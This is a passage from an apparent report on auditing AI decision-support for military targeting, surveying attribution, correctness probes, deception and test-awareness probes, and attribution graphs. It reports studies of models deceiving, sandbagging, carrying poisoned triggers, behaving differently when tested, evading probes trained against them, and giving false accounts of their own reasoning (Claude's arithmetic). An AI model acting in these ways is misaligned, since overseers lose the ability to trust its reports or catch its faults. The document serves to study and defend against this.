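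Replacing words instead of deleting them could reverse the verdict on an attribution. With Llama 3.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores beat random words 86% of the time when words were deleted, but 43% of the time when Basu and Chakraborty replaced them with words from other examples. A vendor could therefore make the same explanation look good or useless by quoting only one of the figures. To guard against this, assurance staff could run both tests on their own reports, for example by deleting B in one and replacing it with an unrelated site record in the other. Attributions that agreed with words people had marked as important were no more likely to be faithful, so a heat map that looks sensible to an officer isn't evidence of faithfulness.

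These audits covered models much smaller than the largest ones. Delaunay's attribution tests went up to 9 billion parameters. Chlenski and colleagues, at Meta, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a small Gemini model and open models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, but they compared models with one another and did not audit the scores for faithfulness. They scored sentences by removing them one at a time from 3,270 yes/no questions, each with a passage of text. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 when one model's figures perfectly predict another's and 0 when they don't help at all. For a typical pair of models, r² was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the sentence scores. Much of the agreement on answers came from both models tending to answer correctly. Among questions with the same right answer, the two kinds of agreement were about equal. Even so, 0.45 is far below the 0.91 or more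 that measurement noise would allow.

If a vendor hides its model's probabilities, assurance staff might run the attribution on an open model and hope that the result carries over. On the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported the answer, an open model with 14 billion parameters identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple rule based on shared words. On the other two-thirds, the open model succeeded 47% of the time. Five reports that partly repeat one another look more like this second group.

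Chlenski and colleagues also found that open models agreed closely on attention, with a typical r² of 0.90, but that one model's attention weights barely predicted which removals changed another's answer (r² of 0.002). Removal scores, unlike attention weights, measure an effect on the answer. They also need only the model's output probabilities, while attention weights require access to its internals.

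### Attribution compared with the model's own reasons

A correct attribution score is of little use to operators unless it helps them predict the model's behavior. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared attributions and rationales on this basis, using a measure called counterfactual simulatability. They wrote 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage, and put them to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of the model's answer to the first. For the attributions, a Shapley-type method picked the most influential sentence or word, and a fixed template reported it in a line such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the rise in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, when GPT-5 mini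 saw an explanation.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence with its key word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Sentence-level attribution did much better than the reasons the models gave after answering, but worse than the reasoning they wrote beforehand. In Hong and Roth's earlier study of GPT-4, rationales written before and after the answer were about equally helpful. That study's test reworded a question, while this one asks a new question about the same passage, where a chain of thought that works through the passage is more useful.

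That suggests a limit on what the table shows. The prompt that Hong and Roth print for GPT-5 mini contains both questions and the first answer but not the passage, so any explanation that quoted the passage also supplied missing facts. A randomly chosen sentence improved predictions of Llama's answers by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked sentence. Choosing the right sentence mattered, but some of the benefit came from having more text. The same was true of the chains of thought. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average, about three-quarters of the improvement for Llama's own answers. An operator who already has all five reports would gain less from either the quoted sentences or the reasoning.

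The advantage of attribution over post-hoc rationales also depends on which model is predicting. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5 mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor for the Llama explanations, the top sentence added only 3.9 points and the post-hoc rationale 1.6, while the chain of thought still added 17.9. With GPT-5 mini, the top sentence corrected 265 predictions and made 61 correct ones wrong. Because both predictors were language models, these results do not show that a person would benefit in the same way.

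For display designers, the most useful result is about fluent rewriting. Hong and Roth asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite the selected evidence as one concise sentence without adding anything. The rewrite read more smoothly but lost most of the evidence's value. A display for the depot would therefore do better to quote the sentence from report B word for word, with its date, than to have a second model explain that the system appears to rely on site records.

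### What a high score for report B leaves open

In the version of the case where the word "warehouse" in report B settled the classification, removing B would sharply lower the probability of that classification. Removing one sentence at a time, and then one word at a time, would narrow the cause down to "warehouse". The operator would learn that four of the five reports in the rationale hardly mattered. Attribution can identify the reports that mattered better than the rationale can, because it tests what happens when each one is removed.

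The score would be just as high if the record were a day old and correct. The tester can learn a little more by altering B instead of removing it, for instance by changing its date to last week. If the probability stays the same, the model probably isn't using the date, which matters for every recommendation the system makes. But the tester can't learn from any rerun that the army has given up the lease.

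Attribution can also score only the text that reached the model. If the officials' account of Minab is right, a perfect attribution of a recommendation based on the main targeting database would have ranked the records in that database but would not have shown that the analyst's remarks were missing.

Attribution also stops short of the original reports when a decision-support system summarizes them before the model reads them. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured a related effect on a model's citations. With heavily compressed summaries, the summaries supported 86% of the citations, but the original passages supported only 12%. Both figures come from an automated checker that nobody has calibrated against human readers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Report E is a digest, so an operator who traces an answer to E has still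 not reached the informant.

Language models can produce plausible text from what they learned in training, so some of the influence on an answer may not come from the input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) gives this as a reason why removing the most important sentences may change an output less than expected. In the D and E example, the 0.30 that remains without the fuel reports could come from A, B and C, or from the model's general tendency to call buildings in military reports depots. The tester can separate these by running the model with no reports, but that is an unusual input, so the result may not mean much.

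The scores also do not replace the rationale's statement of confidence, because they divide up the probability of the answer without showing whether that probability is reliable. Vendors' own labels can add to the confusion. Delaunay found that four of the decision models calculated their "confidence" figure with a fixed formula for how concentrated the probabilities were, so an answer with a probability of 0.90 came with a confidence of 0.63. Neither figure measures how often such answers are right.

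The rationale's criterion, "regular military deliveries", is the hardest part to check with input attribution. Finding that the answer depended mainly on "warehouse" makes the stated criterion doubtful but doesn't identify the real one. The model might have taken the record as proof that the army uses the building now, or it might simply associate the word with depots, whoever owns them. Replacing "army warehouse" with "furniture warehouse" would help to separate these explanations, but only if the tester had thought of both. Input scores alone don't separate them, because they don't describe what the network computed between reading the word and giving the answer.

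## Probes that read one property from a model's activations

Rerunning the model on altered reports can show that "warehouse" determined the classification, but not what the network computed after reading the word. A probe is a small classifier that examines this computation by reading one property from the model's activations, such as whether the answer is likely to be wrong. Of the jobs a rationale does, a probe comes closest to doing that of signalling doubt, for which Mayne and colleagues found the models' own confidence labels almost useless. But a probe returns only a number, so it doesn't give the operator a list of reports or a criterion.

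### Building a probe

Suppose assurance staff want a probe that flags flawed building classifications.

1. They collect past cases in which they know whether the model's classification was sound, and label each case 1 for flawed or 0 for sound.
2. They run the model on every case and save its activations at a chosen layer. The saved list of numbers, h, can come from one piece of text, such as the last, or from an average over many.
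3. They fit the probe, p = sigmoid(w·h + b). Every activation has its own weight in w, and w·h is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights. Adding b shifts that sum, and the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. A fitting program adjusts w and b until p comes as close as possible to the labels. The language model itself does not change.
4. They choose a threshold. The probe raises an alert whenever p is above it.
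5. They test the probe on cases unlike those in step 1, such as reports from another region or in another format.

A toy model might have two activations, 2.0 and −1.0. If the probe's weights are 0.8 and −0.5 and b is −1.1, the total is 1.6 + 0.5 − 1.1 = 1.0, and p is 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the staff would get an alert. Real models have hundreds or thousands of activations for each piece of text at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

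A probe also takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

The choice of layer and text in step 2 affects a probe's performance more on new kinds of task than on the kind used for training. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to detect unreliable answers in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They discarded the answers each probe rated least reliable and measured how much better the remaining answers were, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is the best possible result. On the kind of question used for training, a middle-layer probe scored 0.58 and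 a last-layer probe 0.52. On a different kind of task, the scores were 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging the activations over the whole answer also worked better on the new task than reading only the answer's last piece (0.25 against 0.09).

A probe can also pick up a shortcut, such as the length of a request. Most studies measure probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flawed case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting, before the model writes anything, whether its code will pass a set of tests. Request length alone gave 0.657, because long requests tend to be harder. The study therefore removed the part of each activation that could be predicted linearly from length. Staff building a depot probe would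 need similar comparisons, for instance with the number of reports in the file.

### Present in the activations, but not necessarily used

Suppose a probe can detect from the activations whether a site record is more than two years old. Changing the date on report B might still leave the classification unchanged, because the network can encode the record's age without using it. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations. To show that the model used it, the tester would have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

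*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports such a gap in medicine. Probes could use the activations to tell several kinds of failure apart, but pushing the activations in a fixed direction did not correct the failures. The models may still have used the information, since a fixed push may be too crude. A probe that fails to find a property does not prove that the property is absent, because it may be present in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't capture.

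If a probe's reading reliably predicts errors, staff can use it as a warning whether or not the model itself uses the information. Whether the model uses it matters when someone presents the reading as an explanation. "The model registered that the record was old" does not mean "the model discounted the record because it was old", but an operator would easily confuse the two.

### Probes for wrong answers

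Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested how well correctness probes transfer across medical questions. They had a language model rewrite 500 exam questions in four styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand, each with a right and a wrong answer. They trained probes on the textbook versions, using four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the style lowered AUROC by about 0.10, and changing the medical specialty lowered it by 0.03. Moving to two other collections of exam questions lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21, and a difference in question format did not explain the larger drop. The researchers conclude that the probe responds partly to the structure of its dataset. A probe trained on one headquarters' reports might therefore work on terse field notes but do badly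 on another headquarters' files.

Even ordinary typing errors shift the activations that a probe reads. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), the shift is large at the misspelled word and fades quickly in later text. Reading the activations at a later point reduced the probe's performance loss to 0.6 percentage points, while training the probe on text with errors still left a loss of 3.7 points.

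Stacey and colleagues compared probes with a much simpler signal, the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on their scale from 0 (random) to 1 (ideal).

| Data used to train the probe | Probe, short answers | Model's own probability, short answers | Probe, long answers | Model's own probability, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
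| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Several other datasets, some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The probe did better than the probability only on data like its training data. For short answers, such as the label "supply depot", the probability would probably have been the better warning on new kinds of files, and it needs no access to the model's internals. For long answers, such as a written course of action, neither signal was much use outside the training data. Stacey and colleagues also tried combining the two signals, relying less on the probe the further a case was from its training data. On short answers, this combination scored about as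 well as the better of the two.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Legible Failures* (2026) examined errors in matching entities to obligations stated in the prompt. A probe fitted once kept an average advantage of 0.10 over the model's own confidence when vocabulary, filler text or the amount of interfering material changed. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) trained probes on some types of error that models make when they call external software, such as missing values, and tested them on others, such as invented tools. The AUROC stayed above 0.75 for many models. But transfer can work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a probe of a model's evaluation of its answers, trained on whether one sentence follows from another, reached 0.934 on trivia questions. A probe trained on trivia questions reached 0.587 on the sentence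 task, close to chance. The encouraging results come from narrow changes within one kind of task, so they don't really contradict Stacey and colleagues.

Before seeking access to activations, assurance staff should check whether simpler signals do as well. Mishra and colleagues' probes beat two such signals, the model's uncertainty over its next word and its consistency over repeated answers, by 6 to 11 points of AUROC. The probes only matched a third signal, the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether an answer would be right from the first 48 pieces of the model's reasoning, before any answer appeared. Its AUROC was 0.758, against 0.641 for a simple classifier based on the words, but a fine-tuned language model that read the same text predicted about as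 well as the probe.

Users of a probe also have to decide what to do when it raises an alert. *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026) tested detectors of wrong answers on two legal tasks, predicting bail decisions and violations of statutes. Withholding doubtful predictions gave higher accuracy than reversing them, but reversing them kept an answer for every case. If a model labeled a building a supply depot, withholding would mean sending the file to an analyst. Reversing would change the label to "not a depot" because of a warning that contains no new information about the building.

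Like input attribution, a correctness probe cannot detect that the army gave up the lease. It could still learn that classifications based on old site records are often wrong, if its training data included enough such cases.

### Probes for deception

Commanders might also want to know whether a model internally represents its stated reasons as false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known attempt to detect this, a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The study placed the same true statement after two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn from the model's apparent intent rather than the fact itself. On tests that included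 concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and tested the probe on ten datasets of deceptive behaviour, where it averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game where the model was instructed to lie, but 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set of lies told under pressure. They then wrote 57 new pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and trained a probe on each. The wording of the instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for about 3%. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, an upper limit that a user could not expect to reach.

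When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the probes were nearly perfect on nine of the ten datasets. They advise deciding which kind of deception matters and building a probe for it. This is sensible for a company that knows what to look for, but harder for an armed force to follow when its adversary chooses the method.

A probe can also score well by reading something other than deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 short answers from three models, half of them written in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of eight earlier probes separated the false answers from the true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the instructions for every false answer included a role, so a probe could succeed by detecting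 the role. When von Klinski and colleagues used the same role for true and false answers, the AUROC of one probe built on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of another, which involves asking the model "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

Another test checked whether the probes confused honesty with following instructions. The model was told to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, and the researchers supplied a correct answer in the wrong brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. Every earlier probe scored below chance, except one that was inverted from the start. The others tended to rate the wrong answer in square brackets as the honest one. Staff formats are strict, so a decision-support system could easily produce a false report in the correct format. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples where following the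 instruction meant giving a false answer. It scored 0.976 with the shared role and passed the bracket test, but they expect that other confusions remain. *Rift* (2026) shows why even a perfect score deserves suspicion. Its probe transferred from lies about geography to lies about science and history without an error, but there were only 12 facts per subject, and the probe may have learned the surface structure of the prompts.

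A poisoned model also may not deceive in the sense that these probes look for. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish a conditioned response, like an opossum playing dead, from an act chosen for its effect on someone's beliefs, like a bluff at poker. An adversary could train a model to identify a building as a "supply depot" whenever a certain phrase appears. The model might do so as a conditioned response, with no internal sign of intent, so a probe for intent could miss it and the building could be added to a target list.

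### Probes for recognition of a test

Test results are a poor guide to operations if a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Researchers have therefore looked for that recognition in the model's activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes that need no fitting. Each probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for prompts that describe testing and for prompts that describe deployment. Repeating this for 80 layers and six datasets gave 480 probes, and the researchers picked the best one for each dataset.

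Across 35 open models, the best probe in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) distinguished test contexts from deployment contexts with an AUROC of 0.86. The signal was usually strongest slightly before the middle layer. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its layout and found that standard probes followed the layout. They classed more than 94% of deployment prompts written like benchmark questions as tests, and missed tests written casually. A probe trained on matched pairs followed the purpose better, but both kinds of probe classed every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as deployment.

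Probes also perform poorly when the model doesn't mention being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on predicting a marker used to study this unspoken recognition. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and its results on two of them could have been chance. For now, assurance staff would gain more from making test files look like operational ones than from using a probe that may only detect tidy formatting.

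### Long files, and the probes Google put into service

The largest published trial in a working product concerned misuse by users, not the model's own errors. Kramár and colleagues built probes that flag requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled many of the examples. Harmless questions about security are hard to distinguish from harmful ones, much as a wholesaler's night deliveries look like an army's.

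The team set the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm counted ten times as much as a missed attack if it was on ordinary traffic, and less than half as much if it was on a harmless security question. The team trained most of the probes on short requests, then tested them on new ones, some padded with computer code to hundreds of thousands of words or more. The table gives the percentage of errors.

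| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long files missed | False alarms on ordinary long files | Attacks disguised by another AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the text | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 14.2 |
| Selected probe (weighted averages in a sliding window) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 |

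The first row shows a nearly complete failure, caused by averaging. Suppose 100 pieces of harmful text score 4 each and everything else scores −1. In a request of 200 pieces, the average is (400 − 100) ÷ 200 = 1.5, well above a threshold of zero. In a file of 100,000 pieces, it is (400 − 99,900) ÷ 100,000, or about −1. Averaging would miss one misleading sentence in a large intelligence file for the same reason. Taking the highest running average finds the sentence, but gives a long file many more chances to trigger a false alarm.

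The selected probe avoids both problems by averaging over short windows, with more weight on the most relevant pieces, and taking the highest average. Training on long files also worked, but cost 22 times as much. No design handled every kind of change. The disguised attacks are the most worrying for military use, because an opponent is looking for inputs that the detector misses.

Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8%. A military version could send the uncertain cases to an analyst, who can check sources outside the file.

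### What an alert is worth

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms if flawed recommendations are rare. In an invented case, 20 of 1,000 recommendations are flawed, and a probe catches 90% of the flawed ones but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It catches 18 flawed recommendations, misses 2, and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound ones. Of its 67 alerts, 18 (27%) are correct.

The same probe looks much better in laboratory tests, where the two kinds of case are often equally common. Mishra and colleagues' test sets, for example, contain as many wrong answers as right ones.

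| Setting | Flawed | Sound | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, 5% false alarms | 20 | 980 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Operations, 1% false alarms | 20 | 980 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Balanced test set, 5% false alarms | 500 | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Raising the threshold would cut false alarms but also catch fewer flaws, so the case in the second row needs a better probe. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that AUROC measures only ranking, and that a probe's practical value also depends on its threshold, calibration and cost. If a probe is calibrated, about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 are flawed. The raw scores from Mishra and colleagues' probes were badly miscalibrated, so staff could not have read them as probabilities.

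An alert that is wrong three times out of four can still help analysts decide which recommendations to check first. An analyst with time to check the 67 flagged recommendations would find 18 of the 20 flawed ones, leaving only 2 among the other 933. But an operator who took each alert as proof of a flaw would reject 49 sound recommendations, so the alert would have to be worded to prevent that. There is also a risk that staff will treat a recommendation without an alert as checked.

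### Where military labels would come from

All these figures depend on someone knowing which examples were flawed. Tests can settle this for computer code, and an answer key can for an exam, but labeling longer text already requires judgment. When Stacey and colleagues trained a probe on long answers labeled by one automated grader, it scored 0.39 against that grader's labels. When they trained it on a language model's grades instead, it scored −0.08 against the first grader's labels, so the probe had learned something different from each set of labels.

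Deception is harder still to label. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a training example as a lie when the model has instructions to deceive and gets wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Smith and colleagues question whether a model that obeys such an instruction is deceiving anyone or playing a part. They add that a prompt can change what a model takes to be true. If the instructions state that the building is a depot and the model repeats it, the reply may contradict the model's earlier answers without being a lie. They consider several workarounds, including labels taken from the chain of thought, and judge none sufficient alone.

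For building classifications, exercises would be the most controllable source of labelled cases. Staff could write the reports, plant a stale record or a duplicated informant, and know which cases contain a fault. But invented files may have a recognisable style, and the probe could learn to detect that instead of the fault.

Cases from real operations would be more realistic, but their labels would be less certain. Troops who enter a building can establish what it was, but they enter few buildings, and mostly those that someone had already judged important. Recommendations that an operator rejected may never be checked. An assessment after a strike may rely on the same images and records as the recommendation. If the officials' account of Minab is right, a probe trained on labels from the main targeting database would have learned that the school's outdated classification was sound.

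A panel of analysts could review a sample of the model's classifications using sources the model never saw. They would need to label separately whether each classification was correct and whether the reports supported it. The depot recommendation might be correct by luck, and a probe trained only on outcomes would learn to classify it as sound. Whether a building is a lawful target is a legal judgment that depends on circumstances, so no single label can settle it in advance.

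Stacey and colleagues trained each probe on 1,800 examples. If half of those had to be flawed and only 2% of real recommendations are, reviewers would have to work through about 45,000 recommendations to find 900. Exercises could supply the missing examples, but then the test on real cases becomes more important, and it must use labels from a different source. The probe would fit only one version of one model, so the staff would have to recheck it after every update. Training the model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to keep the behaviour without producing the signal the probe detects.

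## Sparse features, attribution graphs and causal tests

A probe detects only properties that assurance staff thought to label in advance. If the word "warehouse" settled the depot classification through an association nobody had suspected, a probe for old records or wrong answers would not reveal it. Sparse features need no labels. A program learns them from the model's activations, and people then work out what each one represents. Researchers can link the features into a map of the steps towards one answer, then change a feature while the model runs to test whether the map is accurate. These tools come closest to replacing the part of the rationale that states the criterion.

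### Rewriting an activation as a few named directions

Individual neurons, the units that produce the numbers in a model's layers, are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to models representing more concepts than they have neurons. A concept can still correspond to a direction, which is a particular pattern across all the numbers in a layer.

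A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the standard recipe, which rewrites a list of activations, x, as a sum:

x̂ = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + … + b

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Each f is a direction that stays fixed after training, each a is that direction's strength on the current input, and b is a fixed offset. The autoencoder calculates the strengths from x. It has far more directions than x has numbers, but on any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

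loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number that the researchers choose.

Suppose x is (2.1, 1.1, 1.0) and the autoencoder uses the direction (1, 0, 0.5) at strength 2 and the direction (0, 1, 0) at strength 1. With no offset, they add up to (2, 1, 1), so the reconstruction error is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.02. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.60 and the loss is 0.62. Adding the direction (1, 0, 0) at strength 0.1 would correct the first number and cut the error to 0.01, but the penalty would rise to 0.62 and the loss to 0.63. Training therefore favours using only the first two directions and discards the remainder, even if the model's output depends on it.

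Researchers name a feature by reading passages that activate it strongly. The label is their interpretation and can be imprecise. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones. One of their analyses used a feature that responds to "Michael Jordan" but responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A feature labelled "military logistics" might likewise respond to any large building with a loading bay, and for the depot the difference between a military site and a civilian one is what matters.

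### From features to a graph

A list of active features does not show which of them led to the answer. To find out, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in the network, whereas a transcoder learns to predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed output of that layer and every later one. The training loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

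They then build an attribution graph for one prompt and one piece of the output:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record the active features, around a hundred for each piece of text.
2. They substitute the transcoder for the parts of the network it imitates, and add error terms to cover the difference, so that the substitute gives exactly the same output on this prompt.
3. They calculate how strongly each feature influenced each later one, by multiplying the earlier feature's strength by the weight of the connection between them.
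4. They prune the graph, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and gives up about a fifth of the behaviour it explained.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

A feature becomes active if the sum of the influences on it exceeds its threshold. In an invented graph for the depot, a feature for "army storage site" has a threshold of 0.8 and receives three influences.

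| Earlier feature | Strength | Connection weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warehouse", from report B | 4.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Trucks at night, from report A | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Commercial delivery, from report C | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.3 |

Without the truck feature, the total would be 1.0 and "army storage site" would stay active. Without the "warehouse" feature, the total would be 0.1 and "army storage site" would become inactive. Input attribution could already have shown that the word "warehouse" mattered. The graph also shows that the word's influence passes through the idea that the army uses the building now, and an analyst can dispute that idea.

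The graph leaves out some of the computation. Its error terms have no interpretation, so they can contain an important step that the graph doesn't show. The method also takes the network's attention as given, so it traces the information that moved from report B to the answer but doesn't explain why the network drew on B rather than something else. Each graph covers only one piece of text, so one might be enough for the label "supply depot", but a paragraph recommending a course of action would need many.

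### Changing a feature to test the graph

The graph describes a substitute for the model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. In ablation, the tester sets an internal quantity to zero. In patching, the tester replaces it with the value it took on a different input. The effect is the difference in some output, such as the score of the answer:

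effect = output after the change − output before it

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph had a step for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", as well as a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized the link between Dallas and Austin would not have changed its answer this way.

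Their medical example is closer to decision support. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check. The model chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active, activated mainly by the pregnancy and to a lesser extent by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a sign of gallbladder trouble, the alternative diagnosis whose features had also been active in the graph.

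So the rationale gave the right diagnosis, and the graph showed how much each symptom contributed to it. In another case, the rationale matched the graph less closely. The model proposed asking a tired, breathless man about chest pain, partly to check for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, but the features for that condition received only weak input from any symptom in the prompt. These were all textbook cases, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against using them to justify trusting medical answers without a human expert.

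Assurance staff could test the depot's classification in the same way. They would suppress the truck features, then the "army storage site" features, and check each time whether the classification changes. They could also patch in the features from a file about a furniture warehouse.

Part of such a test can succeed automatically, because in Anthropic's procedure the tester holds the altered features fixed over a range of layers, so any effect inside that range has to agree with the graph's direct links. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues found that results across prompts generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. If suppressing a feature doesn't change the answer, the result is also ambiguous, because networks often have a second route to the same answer that compensates for the loss of the first.

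### The sum that Claude explained wrongly

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens. The attribution graph showed a different method. One group of features estimated the total at about 92, another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ended in 5, and together they produced 95.

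Tests on the features supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough total and added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, although the same pattern, with 6 added to 6, would have given 92. They advise against reading too much into the exact digits.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but it learns to do arithmetic through whatever internal changes made its answers more accurate in training. A depot rationale that cites agreement among sources could likewise imitate analysts' reports in the training text.

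Written reasoning that comes before the answer can go wrong in a similar way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the features matched Claude's written steps when a problem required the square root of 0.64. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. Unlike the earlier hint experiments, this work let the researchers observe how the model produced its explanation. The backward reasoning is a stronger finding than the missing calculation, because the method misses much of the computation and may have missed a calculation that did happen.

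Anthropic's researchers also found that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport an unknown man called Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer, but when the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, it answered chess. The same kind of error can occur without intervention when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The name of a well-known town or army unit in the depot file might similarly suppress the model's caution without providing any information about the building. Staff who suspected this would have specific features to look for, which they would not have if the model had only reported "high confidence".

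### How often it works, and the hours it takes

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that the cases they published are the successes, and that even in these, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. They judged for themselves what counted as insight and chose prompts that interested them, so the rate for intelligence files might be lower or higher.

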